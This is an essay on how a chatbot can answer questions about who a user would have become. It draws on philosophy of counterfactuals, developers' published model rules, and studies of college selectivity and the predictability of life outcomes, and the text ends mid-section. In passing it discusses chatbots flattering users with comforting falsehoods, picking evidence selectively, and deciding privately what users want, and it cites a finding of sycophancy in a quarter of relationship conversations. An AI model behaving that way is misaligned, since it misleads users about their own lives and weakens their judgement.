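# How an AI should answer when users ask who they would have become

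## What people ask for and what a counterfactual about a life means

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if something in the past had been different. Historians use counterfactuals to argue about causes, and courts use them to assign responsibility. Most people also wonder how their own lives would have gone if they had taken a certain job or moved to a certain city. People now ask AI chatbots these questions, and some companies sell apps that simulate the unlived life. A chatbot can describe that life in as much detail as the user likes, but no record of it exists to check the description against.

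Suppose a 40-year-old who has always lived near their home town asks a chatbot, "Who would I be if I had moved abroad at 18?" The move is the branch point, the moment when the imagined life departs from the actual one. The chatbot can answer immediately, which is part of the problem, because the user could be asking for any of four quite different things.

### Forecast, verdict, reassurance, story

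Read literally, "Who would I have become if I had left my town at 18?" is a request to predict what would probably have followed from the move, such as which language the user would speak at home, what sort of work they would do, and whether they would have come back after three years. Other people did leave similar towns at 18, and how their lives went is weak evidence about how the user's might have gone.

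The person may instead want to know whether staying was the right decision. Even a perfect forecast would not answer that. An 18-year-old who stayed to look after a sick parent may have chosen well and ended up poorer for it. The answer depends on what they knew at the time and what they cared about, and a chatbot has only what the user tells it about either.

Someone who types the question at two in the morning after a bad birthday probably wants reassurance that they have not wasted twenty-two years. Information may or may not help with that, and a table of emigrants' incomes almost certainly won't.

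Some users want a story. People enjoy imagining other lives for the same reasons they enjoy novels, and invented details, such as a flat in Lisbon and a Portuguese ex-husband, are more fun than a probability.

A good reply to one of these requests can be a bad reply to another. The Lisbon flat does no harm to a user who wanted fiction, but it could mislead one who is deciding this month whether to emigrate after all and takes the flat as a sign of what they missed. The AI can't tell from the wording alone which kind of reply the user wants, and the user may not have decided.

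### Possible worlds

Most philosophers use possible worlds to explain what makes a counterfactual true. A possible world is a way things could have gone, specified down to the last detail. In *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals*, the philosopher Alan Hájek roughly states the standard view, which Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed around 1970. On this view, "if A were the case, C would be the case" is true exactly when, among the worlds where A is true, C is true in the ones most like the actual world.

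The procedure starts with every world in which the 40-year-old moved abroad at 18. It excludes worlds that differ from the actual one more than necessary, such as those where the person has different parents or where nobody invented the telephone. If the person becomes an architect in all of the remaining worlds, "you would have become an architect" is true. Stalnaker supposed that exactly one closest world remains. Lewis allowed many worlds to tie for closest and required the consequent to hold in all of them. Because there are twenty-two years of life to fill in, a tie among an enormous number of worlds seems hard to avoid.

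The word "similar" also leaves a choice open. Something has to change to get the 18-year-old onto the plane, perhaps a scholarship letter or a quarrel at home that makes staying impossible. Each is a small change to history, but they lead to rather different adults. Hájek thinks the standard view has structural problems with both "the most" and "similar", and a life story helps show why someone might think so.

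The request also leaves out the destination. *Unspecific antecedents* deals with sentences whose "if" clause leaves something open. Anyone who accepts that the match would have been cancelled if it had rained seems committed to saying the same about heavy rain, since heavy rain is a kind of rain. Similarly, "if I had moved abroad, I would be happier" seems to commit the speaker to being happier in Lisbon, in Seoul and anywhere else abroad they could have moved. The general claim would then be false if even one destination would have made them miserable. Hájek uses inferences of this form to argue that most ordinary counterfactuals are false.

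### "Would" against "might"

Under Lewis's account, "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true only if C happens in every one of the closest possible worlds where A happens. If C doesn't happen in even one of those worlds, then "C might not have happened" is true, which contradicts "C would have happened". A blog post that shares its title with Hájek's best-known paper, *Most Counterfactuals are False* (2007), gives the sceptical argument in two steps. Any chance of the opposite outcome, however small, supports a "might not", and a true "might not" rules out the "would". Nearly everything people make counterfactual claims about involves some chance, so on this argument nearly all "would" claims are false.

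Hájek begins *Most Counterfactuals are False* with a coin that nobody will ever toss, and supposes that coin tosses are truly chancy, so that nothing in the state of the world fixes the result in advance. He holds that "if the coin were tossed, it would land heads" is then false, and uses two stories from Stalnaker to show why. In the first, Tweedledee and Tweedledum toss a fair coin, and a thief takes it before they can look. Tweedledee is sure it landed heads and Tweedledum is sure it landed tails. Neither has a reason, but one of them is right. In the second, the thief takes the coin before the toss, and they argue about how it would have landed. Stalnaker sees little temptation to insist that one of them must be right. Hájek goes further and counts both as wrong, because each claims a fact about how the coin would have landed, and there is no such fact if the toss is chancy.

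A user who asks a chatbot who they would have become is in the position of the pair whose coin was never tossed, so there is no result to reveal. People easily imagine that their unlived life is already settled, like a coin lying face down, and that a clever enough machine could reveal it.

Hájek rejects the rule that a high enough chance of an outcome makes it true that the outcome would happen. Suppose the rule holds, and a coin with a one-in-a-million chance of tails were tossed 100 million times. By the rule, the coin would land heads on the first toss, on the second, and so on to the last. Together, these claims imply that it would land heads every time. But the chance of 100 million heads in a row is 0.999999 to the power of 100 million, about 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so by the same rule the coin would *not* land heads every time. The step that combines "would" claims sharing the same "if" clause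 is very hard to give up, so Hájek avoids the contradiction by giving up the rule.

Quantum mechanics appears to leave some chance in almost every physical process, including a tiny chance that a person who jumps does not come down. So "if I were to jump, I would come down" is false too. Hajek's later paper, *Counterfactual scepticism and antecedent-contextualism*, extends this conclusion to most counterfactuals that anyone has ever uttered or thought.

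Hájek reports that in his audiences, philosophers of science tend to accept this, while philosophers of language tend to find it crazy because they start from the principle that we should interpret competent speakers so that most of what they say is true. Part of Hájek's answer is that a false sentence can still be perfectly good to say. The claim about jumping is *assertable* because the exception is too remote for anyone to care about.

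A more direct reply is that chance does not leave the matter open. Hájek sets out this view in *Contra counterfactism* and attributes it to H. Orri Stefánsson, among others. On this view, for any "if" clause, one particular world would have been actual had the clause been true, and this is so because of basic facts about reality that nothing else explains. So one of the Tweedles was right, even though nobody tossed the coin. Hájek grants that the view has some virtues but rejects it.

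For someone asking about their own life, this dispute matters less than it might seem. If Stefánsson is right, there is a fact about who the 40-year-old would have become, but no chatbot can look it up. A flat "you would have become an architect" is then a guess rather than a falsehood, and a chatbot that presents it as knowledge overclaims either way. Hájek's allowance for assertable falsehoods does not help much either. It works for jumping because the chance of not coming down is negligible, but the chance of *not* becoming an architect is enormous, probably far greater than the chance of becoming one. A reader can think Hájek's general thesis absurd and still accept what it implies about life stories. Even readers who doubt that the world is chancy can accept this, because the question doesn't say where the person would have gone or why they would have left, and those gaps already allow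 many different lives.

Claims about chances can still be true. Hájek allows that the circumstances of an imagined toss can fix the probability of heads even though nothing fixes the result. Similarly, "if you had moved to Lisbon and stayed ten years, you would very probably speak Portuguese" can be true, because "probably" is part of the claim about the other life. "Might" claims can also be true, but they are true too easily. For example, the 40-year-old learns nothing from being told that they might have become a monk, even though it is true.

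Adding detail makes a description sound better informed, but it quickly lowers the chance that the whole description is right. Suppose a chatbot describes the life abroad in twenty details, each 90% likely and independent of the others. The chance that all twenty are right is 0.9 to the power of 20, about 12%. Real details about a person's job, partner and flat are far less than 90% likely.

### What the developers' rules require

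Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, are the two developers best known for publishing rules on how their models should behave. Neither set of rules specifically covers questions about who a user would have become, but both cover most of what answering them would involve.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for Claude, and Anthropic uses it in training. Under its honesty standards, Claude should convey as much confidence as the evidence supports, and no less. Claude should not create false impressions through lies, selective emphasis or misleading framing, and should not tell even the white lies that many people consider polite. It may change people's minds with evidence and sound argument, but should not manipulate them by exploiting their psychological weaknesses. It should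 also protect users' ability to reason their way to their own conclusions.

These honesty norms apply to sincere assertions, which Claude offers as true. They do not apply in the same way to performative assertions, which both sides understand as something other than Claude's own view, such as a villain's speech in a role-play or a one-sided essay that the user has asked for. If Claude sincerely told the 40-year-old "You would have married a Portuguese dentist," the claim would be baseless, but the same sentence would be unobjectionable as a line of fiction.

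Askell and colleagues also say that when a request is unclear, Claude should interpret it "neither too literally nor too liberally" and consider the goal behind the immediate wish. Users have the right to make decisions within their own lives, but Claude should also weigh their long-term flourishing without being paternalistic or dishonest.

The current edition of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that OpenAI revised the document because models now encounter situations their instructions do not address, and need to understand people's intentions and values to handle them. The new edition is based on five values, including honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

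*OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that, under the honesty value, the model should be truthful about what it knows, what it does and what it is unsure of. The rule against sycophancy, which means pleasing users at the expense of accuracy or their interests, is that the model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). Users may ask for a particular slant, but the model should not infer that they want one from a guess about what would please them (Newsroom America, 2026).

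The demand for an explicit request comes from the way OpenAI ranks its rules. OpenAI's post *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) distinguishes defaults that context alone can shift, such as tone, from defaults that only an explicit instruction can change, such as truthfulness and objectivity. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz went through the February 2025 edition, which let context alone change the rule about expressing uncertainty but not the rules against lying and sycophancy. Under that arrangement, a user who asks for a vivid answer could remove the hedges without meaning to.

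Two further passages in the new edition bear on the four readings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", since it would be replacing the user's judgement with its own. The model may raise considerations and help someone reflect, but should not treat its prediction of where they will end up as a decision they have already made. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, a German article on how the new edition handles memory, writes that the model should distinguish what a user said from what it inferred about them. Where a matter is unclear or sensitive, it should state its assumption or ask.

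In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) included among its red lines a promise not to let anyone use its models to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy. Mowshowitz found the red lines unchanged a year later.

All of this describes intended behaviour. Askell and colleagues warn that Claude may not always live up to the constitution, and OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Mowshowitz also sees the documents as different in kind, with OpenAI writing rules for action and Anthropic trying to describe a character. On the question about moving abroad, the two documents agree fairly closely and run into the same difficulties.

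### Where the rules pull apart

One mistake is to tell a kind falsehood. The 40-year-old sounds low, and the chatbot replies that they would have been lonely abroad, would have come home within a year, and did the right thing by staying. Concern for the user's wellbeing is a reason to give such an answer, and honesty is a reason not to. In most conversations the user may later discover a comforting falsehood, by learning that the essay was weak or the mole was not harmless, but nobody can find out that the life abroad would have gone well. This removes one of the usual checks on flattery, which is already common in this kind of conversation. Anthropic's study *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, found sycophantic behaviour in 25% of conversations about relationships.

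Flattery can also support an unhappy view of one's life. A user who has decided that their parents ruined their life by keeping them at home may hope to hear that they would otherwise have had a brilliant career, and a chatbot can please them by saying so.

An AI can avoid saying anything false about an unlived life by answering, "It's impossible to know, and every path has its ups and downs," but that tells the user almost nothing. Askell and colleagues reject "hedge-everything" help and the idea that an unhelpful answer is automatically safe. They also suggest that training a model always to recommend professional help when emotions come up may teach it that it is the kind of entity that puts covering itself ahead of the person it is talking to. Training it to add a standard disclaimer to every answer about an unlived life could plausibly have the same effect.

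The empty hedge is also badly calibrated. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often such statements prove true, so underconfidence is as much a failure of calibration as overconfidence. Some things about the life abroad are close to certain, such as that the person would have met different people in their twenties. Others are likely, given a country and a length of stay. A chatbot that treats all of them as equally unknowable misreports the evidence. It is harder to judge how much the evidence can show in a single case, and the answer differs a good deal between a move, a degree and an illness.

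A user may mistake an invented story for a finding. A performative assertion isn't deceptive, because both sides understand that it is performative. But the question "Who would I be if I had moved abroad at 18?" doesn't show whether the user and the chatbot share that understanding. The chatbot may treat it as an invitation to invent, while the user takes the reply as a conclusion drawn from vast knowledge. The user can then be misled even if no sentence in the reply is a lie. Accurate details, such as real rents in Lisbon and real visa rules, increase the risk because they make the invented parts more believable. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations can also build the other life out of things the user once mentioned. The story will then feel uncannily right because it draws on the user's own words.

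Fixing one of these problems can cause another. If the chatbot puts a warning before every sentence, it ruins the story for a user who wanted one, but if it leaves out all the warnings, a user who wanted a forecast gets a false report. If it chooses to reassure a user because they seem sad, it has privately decided what they really want, which OpenAI tells its models not to do. Asking first avoids the guess, but it means answering a wistful question with more questions.

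### Four candidate policies

A developer could train a chatbot to respond to such requests in several ways. Four of them cover most of the ground.

The chatbot could abstain, telling the 40-year-old that nobody can know who they would have become and perhaps explaining briefly why the question has no answer as posed. Abstention differs from the empty hedge because the chatbot openly refuses the question instead of appearing to answer it.

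The AI could describe several ways life commonly goes for people who leave a similar place at a similar age, including returning home within a year, and say roughly how common each is. It would discuss them all in terms of chances, without identifying any one as the life the user would have had.

The chatbot could say that what follows is invention, one of countless possible versions, and then write a full story with details such as a flat, a lift and an ex-husband. The label makes the story's assertions performative rather than sincere, provided the user reads it and still remembers it at the end.

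Alternatively, the chatbot could treat the question as a sign of something in the user's present life and ask about that. The user may be thinking of moving at 40, for example, or an old friend may have come back from abroad last week. The imagined life then mainly serves to start a conversation about the actual one. A developer could also combine these approaches, for instance by having the chatbot ask what prompted the question and then offer the labelled story to anyone who only wanted to daydream.

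## A different university, and what averages say about one person

"What would I have become if I had taken the other university's offer?" is an easier question than the one about moving abroad. The user knows when the choice was made and what the alternative was, and many thousands of people have faced nearly the same choice. Few other questions about an unlived life have such good evidence, because economists have followed some of these people for decades to find out whether a more selective college benefits its students.

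As an invented example, take a 38-year-old American who was admitted in 2006 to both the University of Pennsylvania (Penn), a private Ivy League university, and the University of Michigan, a selective public one. They chose Michigan, became a civil engineer, and have never come close to a top-1% income. They told the chatbot they want its best estimate, not a story.

### People with the same offers

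Graduates of highly selective colleges tend to earn more than other graduates, but this doesn't show that the colleges are the reason. The colleges pick able, ambitious applicants, and employers pay more for the same qualities. Statisticians call this confounding, where a third factor drives both the apparent cause and the apparent effect. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, give an example from the classroom. Students who spend the least time on problem sets tend to get the highest grades, but a struggling student should not conclude that less work would help, because the quick students have more aptitude. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. Researchers need expert knowledge of the causes or a different kind of data, such as results from an experiment or something close to one.

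Admissions officers read essays and recommendation letters that economists never see. In *Estimating the Payoff to Attending a More Selective College*, Dale and Krueger (2002) used the officers' decisions to help account for this hidden information. They compared students who had applied to similar colleges and received the same acceptances and rejections, but enrolled at different places. If Penn and Penn State both accept two students, and one goes to each, the officers have judged both students good enough for Penn, so the two should differ much less in ways economists can't see.

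Dale and Krueger used a survey of people who had entered one of 30 colleges, most of them very selective, in 1976. It covered 14,238 people who were working full-time in 1995. Few people apply to exactly the same colleges, so the researchers treated two colleges as equivalent if their students' average scores on the SAT, an admissions test, fell within the same 25-point band. This let them match 6,335 people with at least one other person.

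Before matching, Dale and Krueger found the usual advantage. Each extra 100 points in a college's average SAT score went with 7.6% higher earnings, even among students with the same test scores, school rank and family income. After matching, the estimate fell to −1.6%, with a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The data were precise enough to rule out a gain of about 3%. A simpler method, which compares students who applied to equally selective colleges whether or not they got in, also gave an estimate of about zero.

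The matching works only if students choose among their offers for reasons unrelated to their earning potential. If the engineer turned Penn down because Michigan offered them a scholarship for exceptional students, they were probably more promising than the average person who accepted Penn's offer. If they turned it down because they doubted they could keep up, they may have been less promising. Dale and Krueger accept that the bias could run in either direction.

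The economist Caroline Hoxby was harsher, calling the approach "much less credible" than others in a passage quoted in the blog post *Hoxby vs. Dale-Krueger on the Selectivity Premium*. Such an objection is stronger if few people turn down the more selective college, because people who make a rare choice are more likely to be unusual in other ways. Hoxby put the share who did so in the 2002 sample at 10%. Dale and Krueger wrote in *Estimating the Return to College Selectivity over the Career* (2011) that this was a mistake and the share was 38%.

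That later study used Social Security records instead of people's own reports of their earnings. It followed the 1976 entrants until 2007 and added people who had started college in 1989. Once Dale and Krueger took account of where students had applied, the average return was again about zero in both groups. Among the 1976 entrants, the average SAT score of the colleges that had *rejected* a student was more than twice as strong a predictor of later earnings as that of the college the student attended. The colleges that rejected the student never taught them, so the link must come from the kind of person who applies there.

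### The waiting list

*Diversifying Society's Leaders?* (Chetty, Deming and Friedman, 2023) links admissions files from several colleges to tax records. It studies the "Ivy-Plus" colleges, which are the eight in the Ivy League plus Chicago, Duke, MIT and Stanford. These colleges put about 10% of applicants on a waiting list and later admit about 3% of the people on it, often to fill a particular gap, such as an instrument missing from the orchestra. If the choice depends on accidents like this, comparing the people who got in with those who didn't comes close to an experiment.

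Chetty and colleagues tested whether waitlisted applicants who were eventually admitted were stronger than those who weren't. If they were, other Ivy-Plus colleges should have admitted them more often too. In the ordinary pool, applicants accepted by one Ivy-Plus college had a 50% chance of getting into another, while those it rejected had less than a 10% chance. Among waitlisted applicants, the chance of getting into another Ivy-Plus college was the same whether or not the first college eventually admitted them.

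Chetty and colleagues point out a weakness in the test. If one college looks for mathematical talent and another for artistic talent, and both talents lead to success, the first could pick people with better prospects whom the second would be no more likely to admit. This is less likely because the qualities the researchers could observe counted in applicants' favour at all of these colleges. Admission from the waiting list wasn't random either, since children of alumni and of the richest 1% of families got in more often. Leaving these groups and recruited athletes out of the analysis barely changed the results.

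The 2023 draft estimates how the same students would have done at an Ivy-Plus college and at an average highly selective public university:

| Outcome | Public university | Ivy-Plus college |
|---|---|---|
| In the top 1% of earners at 33 (predicted) | 10.4% | 15.0% |
| At an elite graduate school at 28 | 6.2% | 11.7% |
| Working for a prestigious employer | 8.0% | 24.5% |

Most people in the study were too young for their income at 33 to be known, so the first row is a prediction based on where they worked or studied at 25. "Prestigious" employers are those that attract unusually many Ivy-Plus graduates without paying exceptionally well, such as leading hospitals and research institutions. The draft's headline result was a 60% increase in the chance of reaching the top 1%, which Chetty, Deming and Friedman (2026) lowered to 50% in the published version of *Diversifying Society's Leaders?*.

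The effect on average earnings was small and statistically insignificant, as in the earlier studies. Chetty and colleagues also applied Dale and Krueger's matching method to their own data and found the same pattern, with little change in average earnings and a gain of about 4 percentage points in the chance of reaching the top 1%. Dale and Krueger had not looked separately at the top, perhaps because their sample was too small.

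A college can greatly improve someone's chance of reaching the top while hardly changing the average earnings rank of its graduates. Suppose 5 in every 100 graduates move from the 97th percentile of earners to the 99th. The share in the top 1% rises by 5 percentage points, but the average rank of all 100 rises by only a tenth of a percentile.

The gain also depends on where the student would otherwise have gone. It was close to zero for applicants whose alternatives were as good as an Ivy-Plus college, and about 4.6 points for those whose alternatives resembled the average selective public university. Michigan is one of the nine public universities in that average, so the comparison suits the engineer well.

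### Two outcomes, only one of them observed

Statisticians describe the engineer's question in terms of potential outcomes, which are the results a person would have under each option, whether or not they took it. The engineer has one potential income after Michigan and another after Penn, and the difference is the effect of Penn on their income. The framework assumes that the Penn income is a definite amount, which Hájek would deny. Even if it is, no one can observe it, because the engineer went to Michigan.

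An experiment can solve this problem for groups. If a lottery sends some people to Penn and others to Michigan, the two groups start out alike on average, so each shows how the other would have done. The difference between their average incomes is the average effect of going to Penn instead of Michigan, but it doesn't show how the effect varies from person to person. An average effect of zero could mean that Penn makes no difference to anyone's income, or that it raises half of all incomes by $20,000 and lowers the other half by the same amount.

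Dale and Krueger give a reason to expect such variation. Williams College is far more selective than Penn State but has no engineering major, so a future engineer would probably earn at least as much after attending Penn State. If students have some idea of what suits them, many who turned down the more selective college may have been right to do so. The comparison would then not measure the effect on the average student.

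For part of their work, Chetty and colleagues wanted to know how all applicants would have done at an Ivy-Plus college. They estimated the missing outcomes by adding the college's average effect to each person's actual result. This is reasonable for comparing large groups, and they found little sign that the effect differed between the groups they could observe. A chatbot that adds the average effect to the engineer's salary does the same calculation for one person, where any departure from the average matters much more.

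### From 60% and 50% to one person

Suppose researchers randomly assign a very large number of people to university A or B. Everyone attends the university they are assigned, and 60% succeed at A while 50% succeed at B. If a particular person went to B and failed, how likely is it that they would have succeeded at A?

The experiment doesn't imply that the answer is 60%, A's success rate, or 10%, the difference between the two rates, though some people would give one or the other. The computer scientists Jin Tian and Judea Pearl published bounds for questions of this kind in 2000, and simple arithmetic is enough to derive them here.

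Take 100 typical people and sort them by their two potential outcomes:

- *a* people would succeed at either university.
- *b* people would succeed only at A.
- *c* people would succeed only at B.
- *d* people would fail at both.

Sixty people succeed at A, so *a* + *b* = 60. Fifty succeed at B, so *a* + *c* = 50. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives *b* − *c* = 10, or *b* = *c* + 10.

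The person failed at B, so they belong to *b* or *d*, which together contain 50 people. They would have succeeded at A only if they belong to *b*, and the probability of that is *b*/50 = (*c* + 10)/50.

The probability now depends only on *c*, the number of people whom A would harm. If A never harms anyone, *c* is 0 and *b* is 10, so the probability is 10/50, or 20%. Since *b* = 10 + *c* and *b* + *d* = 50, *d* = 40 − *c*. The number of people in a group can't be negative, so *c* can be at most 40. In that case *b* is 50, and the probability is 50/50, or 100%.

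| Succeed at either (*a*) | Only at A (*b*) | Only at B (*c*) | Fail at both (*d*) | Chance that someone who failed at B would have succeeded at A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 0 | 40 | 20% |
| 30 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 60% |
| 10 | 50 | 40 | 0 | 100% |

The experiment produces the same result in all three rows, with 60% succeeding at A and 50% at B. Running it on more people would measure those two figures more precisely but would not distinguish between the rows, because that would require sending the same 18-year-old to both universities.

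Outside knowledge can narrow the range. The 60% row applies if success at one university is unrelated to success at the other, which is hard to believe because hard work and talent help almost anywhere. People who fail at B are therefore probably less likely than average to succeed at A, which puts the answer between 20% and 60%. The answer would be 20% only if A harmed nobody, and the example of the engineer at Williams makes that doubtful too.

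The same steps work for any pair of success rates. If *p* is the share who succeed at A and *q* the share who succeed at B, the lowest possible probability is (*p* − *q*)/(1 − *q*), or zero if that is negative. The highest is *p*/(1 − *q*), or 1 if that is above 1.

In the waiting-list study, *p* is 15.0% and *q* is 10.4%. For someone who went to the public university and didn't reach the top 1%, the chance that they would have reached it from an Ivy-Plus college is between 4.6/89.6, about 5%, and 15.0/89.6, about 17%. This range is much narrower because the top 1% is hard to reach from anywhere. Of 100 students like those in the study, about 90 miss it after the public university, and at most 15 of those could have reached it from an Ivy-Plus college. So the engineer can learn something fairly definite about this one outcome, if they resemble the people in the study and the estimates are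 about right.

### Using what is known about the person

The bounds treat the engineer as a random member of a group, although the engineer could tell the chatbot a good deal about themselves. Pearl's procedure for using such facts starts from a structural causal model, a set of equations for how each factor in a situation depends on its causes, including hidden ones. As Chang (2025) describes it in *Individual Causal Inference with Structural Causal Model*, the procedure first infers the person's hidden traits from what actually happened, then changes the choice in the model, and finally recomputes the outcome with those traits held fixed.

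As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose a graduate's salary is $70,000 plus an amount for hidden traits such as drive and talent. Suppose also that going to Penn adds another $5,000 and going to Michigan adds nothing. The engineer went to Michigan and earns $95,000.

1. The hidden traits must account for the $25,000 above the base.
2. The model now sends the same person to Penn, leaving those traits alone.
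3. The new salary is $70,000 + $25,000 + $5,000, or $100,000.

The answer is exact only because the model assumes that Penn adds $5,000 to everyone's salary. In a second model, Penn adds $25,000 for half of all students and subtracts $15,000 for the other half. The average effect is still $5,000, and the engineer's $95,000 salary after Michigan fits both models equally well. But under the second model, they would have earned either $120,000 or $80,000 after Penn, and we can't tell which from their Michigan salary.

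Realistic models make the first step much harder. Chang imagines one with 50 hidden factors and only two facts about the person. Infinitely many combinations would produce those two facts, so the procedure can't identify which one the person has. Chang recommends starting with assumed probabilities for the hidden factors and updating them on the facts. This gives a range of possible answers that depends partly on the assumptions.

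Dale and Krueger's method can be seen as a modest version of the first step, because it treats the list of colleges someone applied to as a clue to their ambition. A chatbot could ask the engineer where else they applied and which colleges rejected them. It would still lack reliable equations for the last step, so any exact salary it predicted after Penn would rest on an untested model. Even with test scores, family background and application history, Dale and Krueger's regressions explained only about 11% of the variation in log earnings.

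### Similar to whom?

In practice, a chatbot will mostly estimate the engineer's chances from the results of a group of similar people, called the reference class. Every person belongs to many such groups, and the estimate can differ depending on which one the chatbot uses.

The choice of college can matter more for some students than the average suggests. Among the people in Dale and Krueger's later study who entered college in 1989, an extra 100 points in a college's average SAT score went with 0.8% lower earnings in 2007, which was indistinguishable from zero. Among the Black and Hispanic students in that group, the same 100 points went with 7.6% higher earnings. For students whose parents averaged 12 years of schooling, a college with a 200-point higher average SAT score raised earnings by 5.2%, but it made almost no difference for those whose parents averaged 16 years. Dale and Krueger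 suggest that selective colleges may give some students useful contacts that others already have through family and friends.

Now suppose the engineer is Black and has two parents with college degrees. The results for Black students suggest a gain from Penn, while those for students with college-educated parents suggest none. A narrower class, such as Black engineers with college-educated parents who turned down Penn for Michigan, would match the engineer more closely, but a study might contain only three such people. A class narrowed to the engineer alone would include no one who went to Penn. In Dale and Krueger's first study, the estimates became less precise as the comparisons became fairer. The standard error rose from 1.6 percentage points with all 14,238 people to 2.2 with the 6,335 matched ones and 3.6 with the 2,330 who had applied to exactly the same colleges.

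The outcome and the period also matter, and place can too. Chetty and colleagues found no significant difference by parental income in how much an Ivy-Plus college improved the chance of reaching the top 1%, as long as the alternative college was the same. Among Dale and Krueger's 1976 entrants, leaving out the historically Black colleges removed most of the apparent advantage for Black and Hispanic students, but among the 1989 entrants the advantage remained. When Chetty and colleagues compared students with the same offers from public colleges in Texas, they found almost no difference in outcomes between the colleges, unlike in California, and could not explain the contrast.

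This freedom of choice makes it easy to flatter a user without stating anything false. If the engineer regrets choosing Michigan, a chatbot can cite the result for Black students and agree that the engineer missed out. If the engineer wants to hear that Michigan was a good choice, it can cite the result for the children of graduates. A careful answer gives both results, or explains why one fits the engineer better.

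### A sample reply

Suppose the engineer has said nothing about their race or their parents. A chatbot could reply:

> Nobody can tell you what you would have earned, but other people's results give some idea. Among people with similar offers, those who went to the more selective college earned about the same, on average, as those who didn't. The clearest differences were at the top. Colleges like Penn raised the chance of being in the top 1% of earners at 33 from roughly 10% to 15%, and almost tripled the chance of working for a prestigious employer. Since you didn't reach the top 1% from Michigan, I'd put the chance that you would have from Penn at between 5% and 17%. I don't have separate figures for engineers, which could differ. The more selective college did seem to raise earnings for people who are Black or Hispanic or whose parents didn't go to college, so it would help to know if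 any of these apply to you. You would have had different classmates and probably different friends, but I can't tell you who they would be or whether you'd be happier.

"Nobody can tell you" is justified because the engineer's income after Penn is a potential outcome that no one observed. The sentence about average earnings rests on both of Dale and Krueger's studies and on the small effect that Chetty and colleagues found. It describes other people, in the past tense, because "You would have earned about the same" is true only if Penn has roughly the same effect on everyone.

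The waiting-list study supports both the rise from 10% to 15% and the claim that the clearest differences were at the top. The matched comparison fits the engineer's case better, because they had offers from both universities and were never on a waiting list. It gave a similar gain of about 4 points. "Almost tripled" comes from the published version of the study. "Colleges like Penn" is deliberately vague because the researchers pooled the Ivy-Plus colleges and did not report a figure for Penn alone.

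The 5% to 17% range comes from the bounds, which take into account that the engineer went to Michigan and missed the top 1%. "Most likely" is justified because even at the upper bound, there is an 83% chance that they would have missed it from Penn too. The remark about engineers is included because the reference class may be wrong for this user, as it would be for an engineer choosing between Penn State and Williams.

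The chatbot asks about race and parents' education because Dale and Krueger's estimates for the 1989 entrants differ by both. It says "did seem to" because those estimates have large standard errors. The claim about classmates needs no study, since the two universities enrol different people and people often make friends with their classmates. The chatbot stops there because the results it relies on concern income, employers and graduate school, which give it no basis for naming the friends or comparing the engineer's happiness in the two lives.

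## A different childhood, and how far lives can be predicted

The engineer who turned down Penn was already 18 when the real and imagined lives diverged. Someone who asks "Who would I be if I had grown up somewhere else, or with other parents?" puts the branch point in early childhood, before school, friends, first jobs and most of what people think of as their character. In this invented case, the user is a 35-year-old pharmacy technician who spent their whole childhood in public housing in Baltimore. They can tell a chatbot a lot about themselves, but nearly all of it happened after the branch point, in Baltimore.

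If childhood largely determined how a person turned out, a chatbot could work out who someone would have become after a different childhood. Sociologists have tested how strongly childhood determines later outcomes, using far more information about each child than any user could type into a chat window.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

The Fragile Families study follows thousands of children born in large American cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Researchers interviewed the parents at the birth and went back when the child was 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. By the time the children were 9, the researchers had also questioned them and their teachers, tested vocabulary and reading, and taken notes on homes and neighbourhoods.

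In 2017, before outsiders could see the age-15 results, the organisers ran a competition to predict six of them (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*). Entrants received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, though many of the values were blank. They could see the age-15 outcomes for half of the families and had to predict them for the others. In total, 160 teams submitted valid predictions, many of them using machine learning.

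The organisers scored each entry with a measure called R²:

R² = 1 − (the model's total squared error ÷ the total squared error from guessing the average every time)

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that does no better than guessing the average scores 0. Salganik and Edin (2024), in *The unpredictability of life outcomes*, give the best score that any team achieved on each outcome:

| Outcome at age 15 | Best R² |
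|---|---|
| Material hardship in the household | 0.23 |
| Child's grade point average (GPA) | 0.19 |
| Child's "grit", or perseverance | 0.06 |
| Eviction | 0.05 |
| Caregiver took part in job training | 0.05 |
| Caregiver lost a job | 0.03 |

Even 0.19 represents only a small improvement over guessing the average GPA for every child. That guess is typically off by about 0.65 points on the study's 1-to-4 scale, and the best of the 160 models was typically off by about 0.59.

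The organisers also built a simple benchmark from four variables. Three described the mother when the child was born (her race or ethnicity, education and marital status), and the fourth was the outcome itself, or something close to it, measured at age nine. The best entries were only somewhat better than this benchmark, and many were worse. The teams used quite different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the true outcomes. Accuracy depended much more on which family was being predicted than on the method.

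A forecast of eviction can be well calibrated and still nearly useless. Only 6% of the families in the training data had been evicted, according to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach for quantifying predictive accuracy*. A forecaster who gives every family a 6% chance will get the overall rate right but have an R² of about zero, because the forecast doesn't distinguish one family from another. A chatbot could likewise give well-calibrated odds about the life a user might have had while knowing almost nothing specific to that user.

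### Why the errors persist

Sara McLanahan, one of the researchers behind the study, gave Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs two possible explanations: either luck plays a major role in people's lives, or social scientists' theories leave out important variables (Princeton SPIA, 2020).

To find out more, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families. They deliberately included many children whose grades were far above or below what the best model had predicted. They divide a model's expected squared error into two parts:

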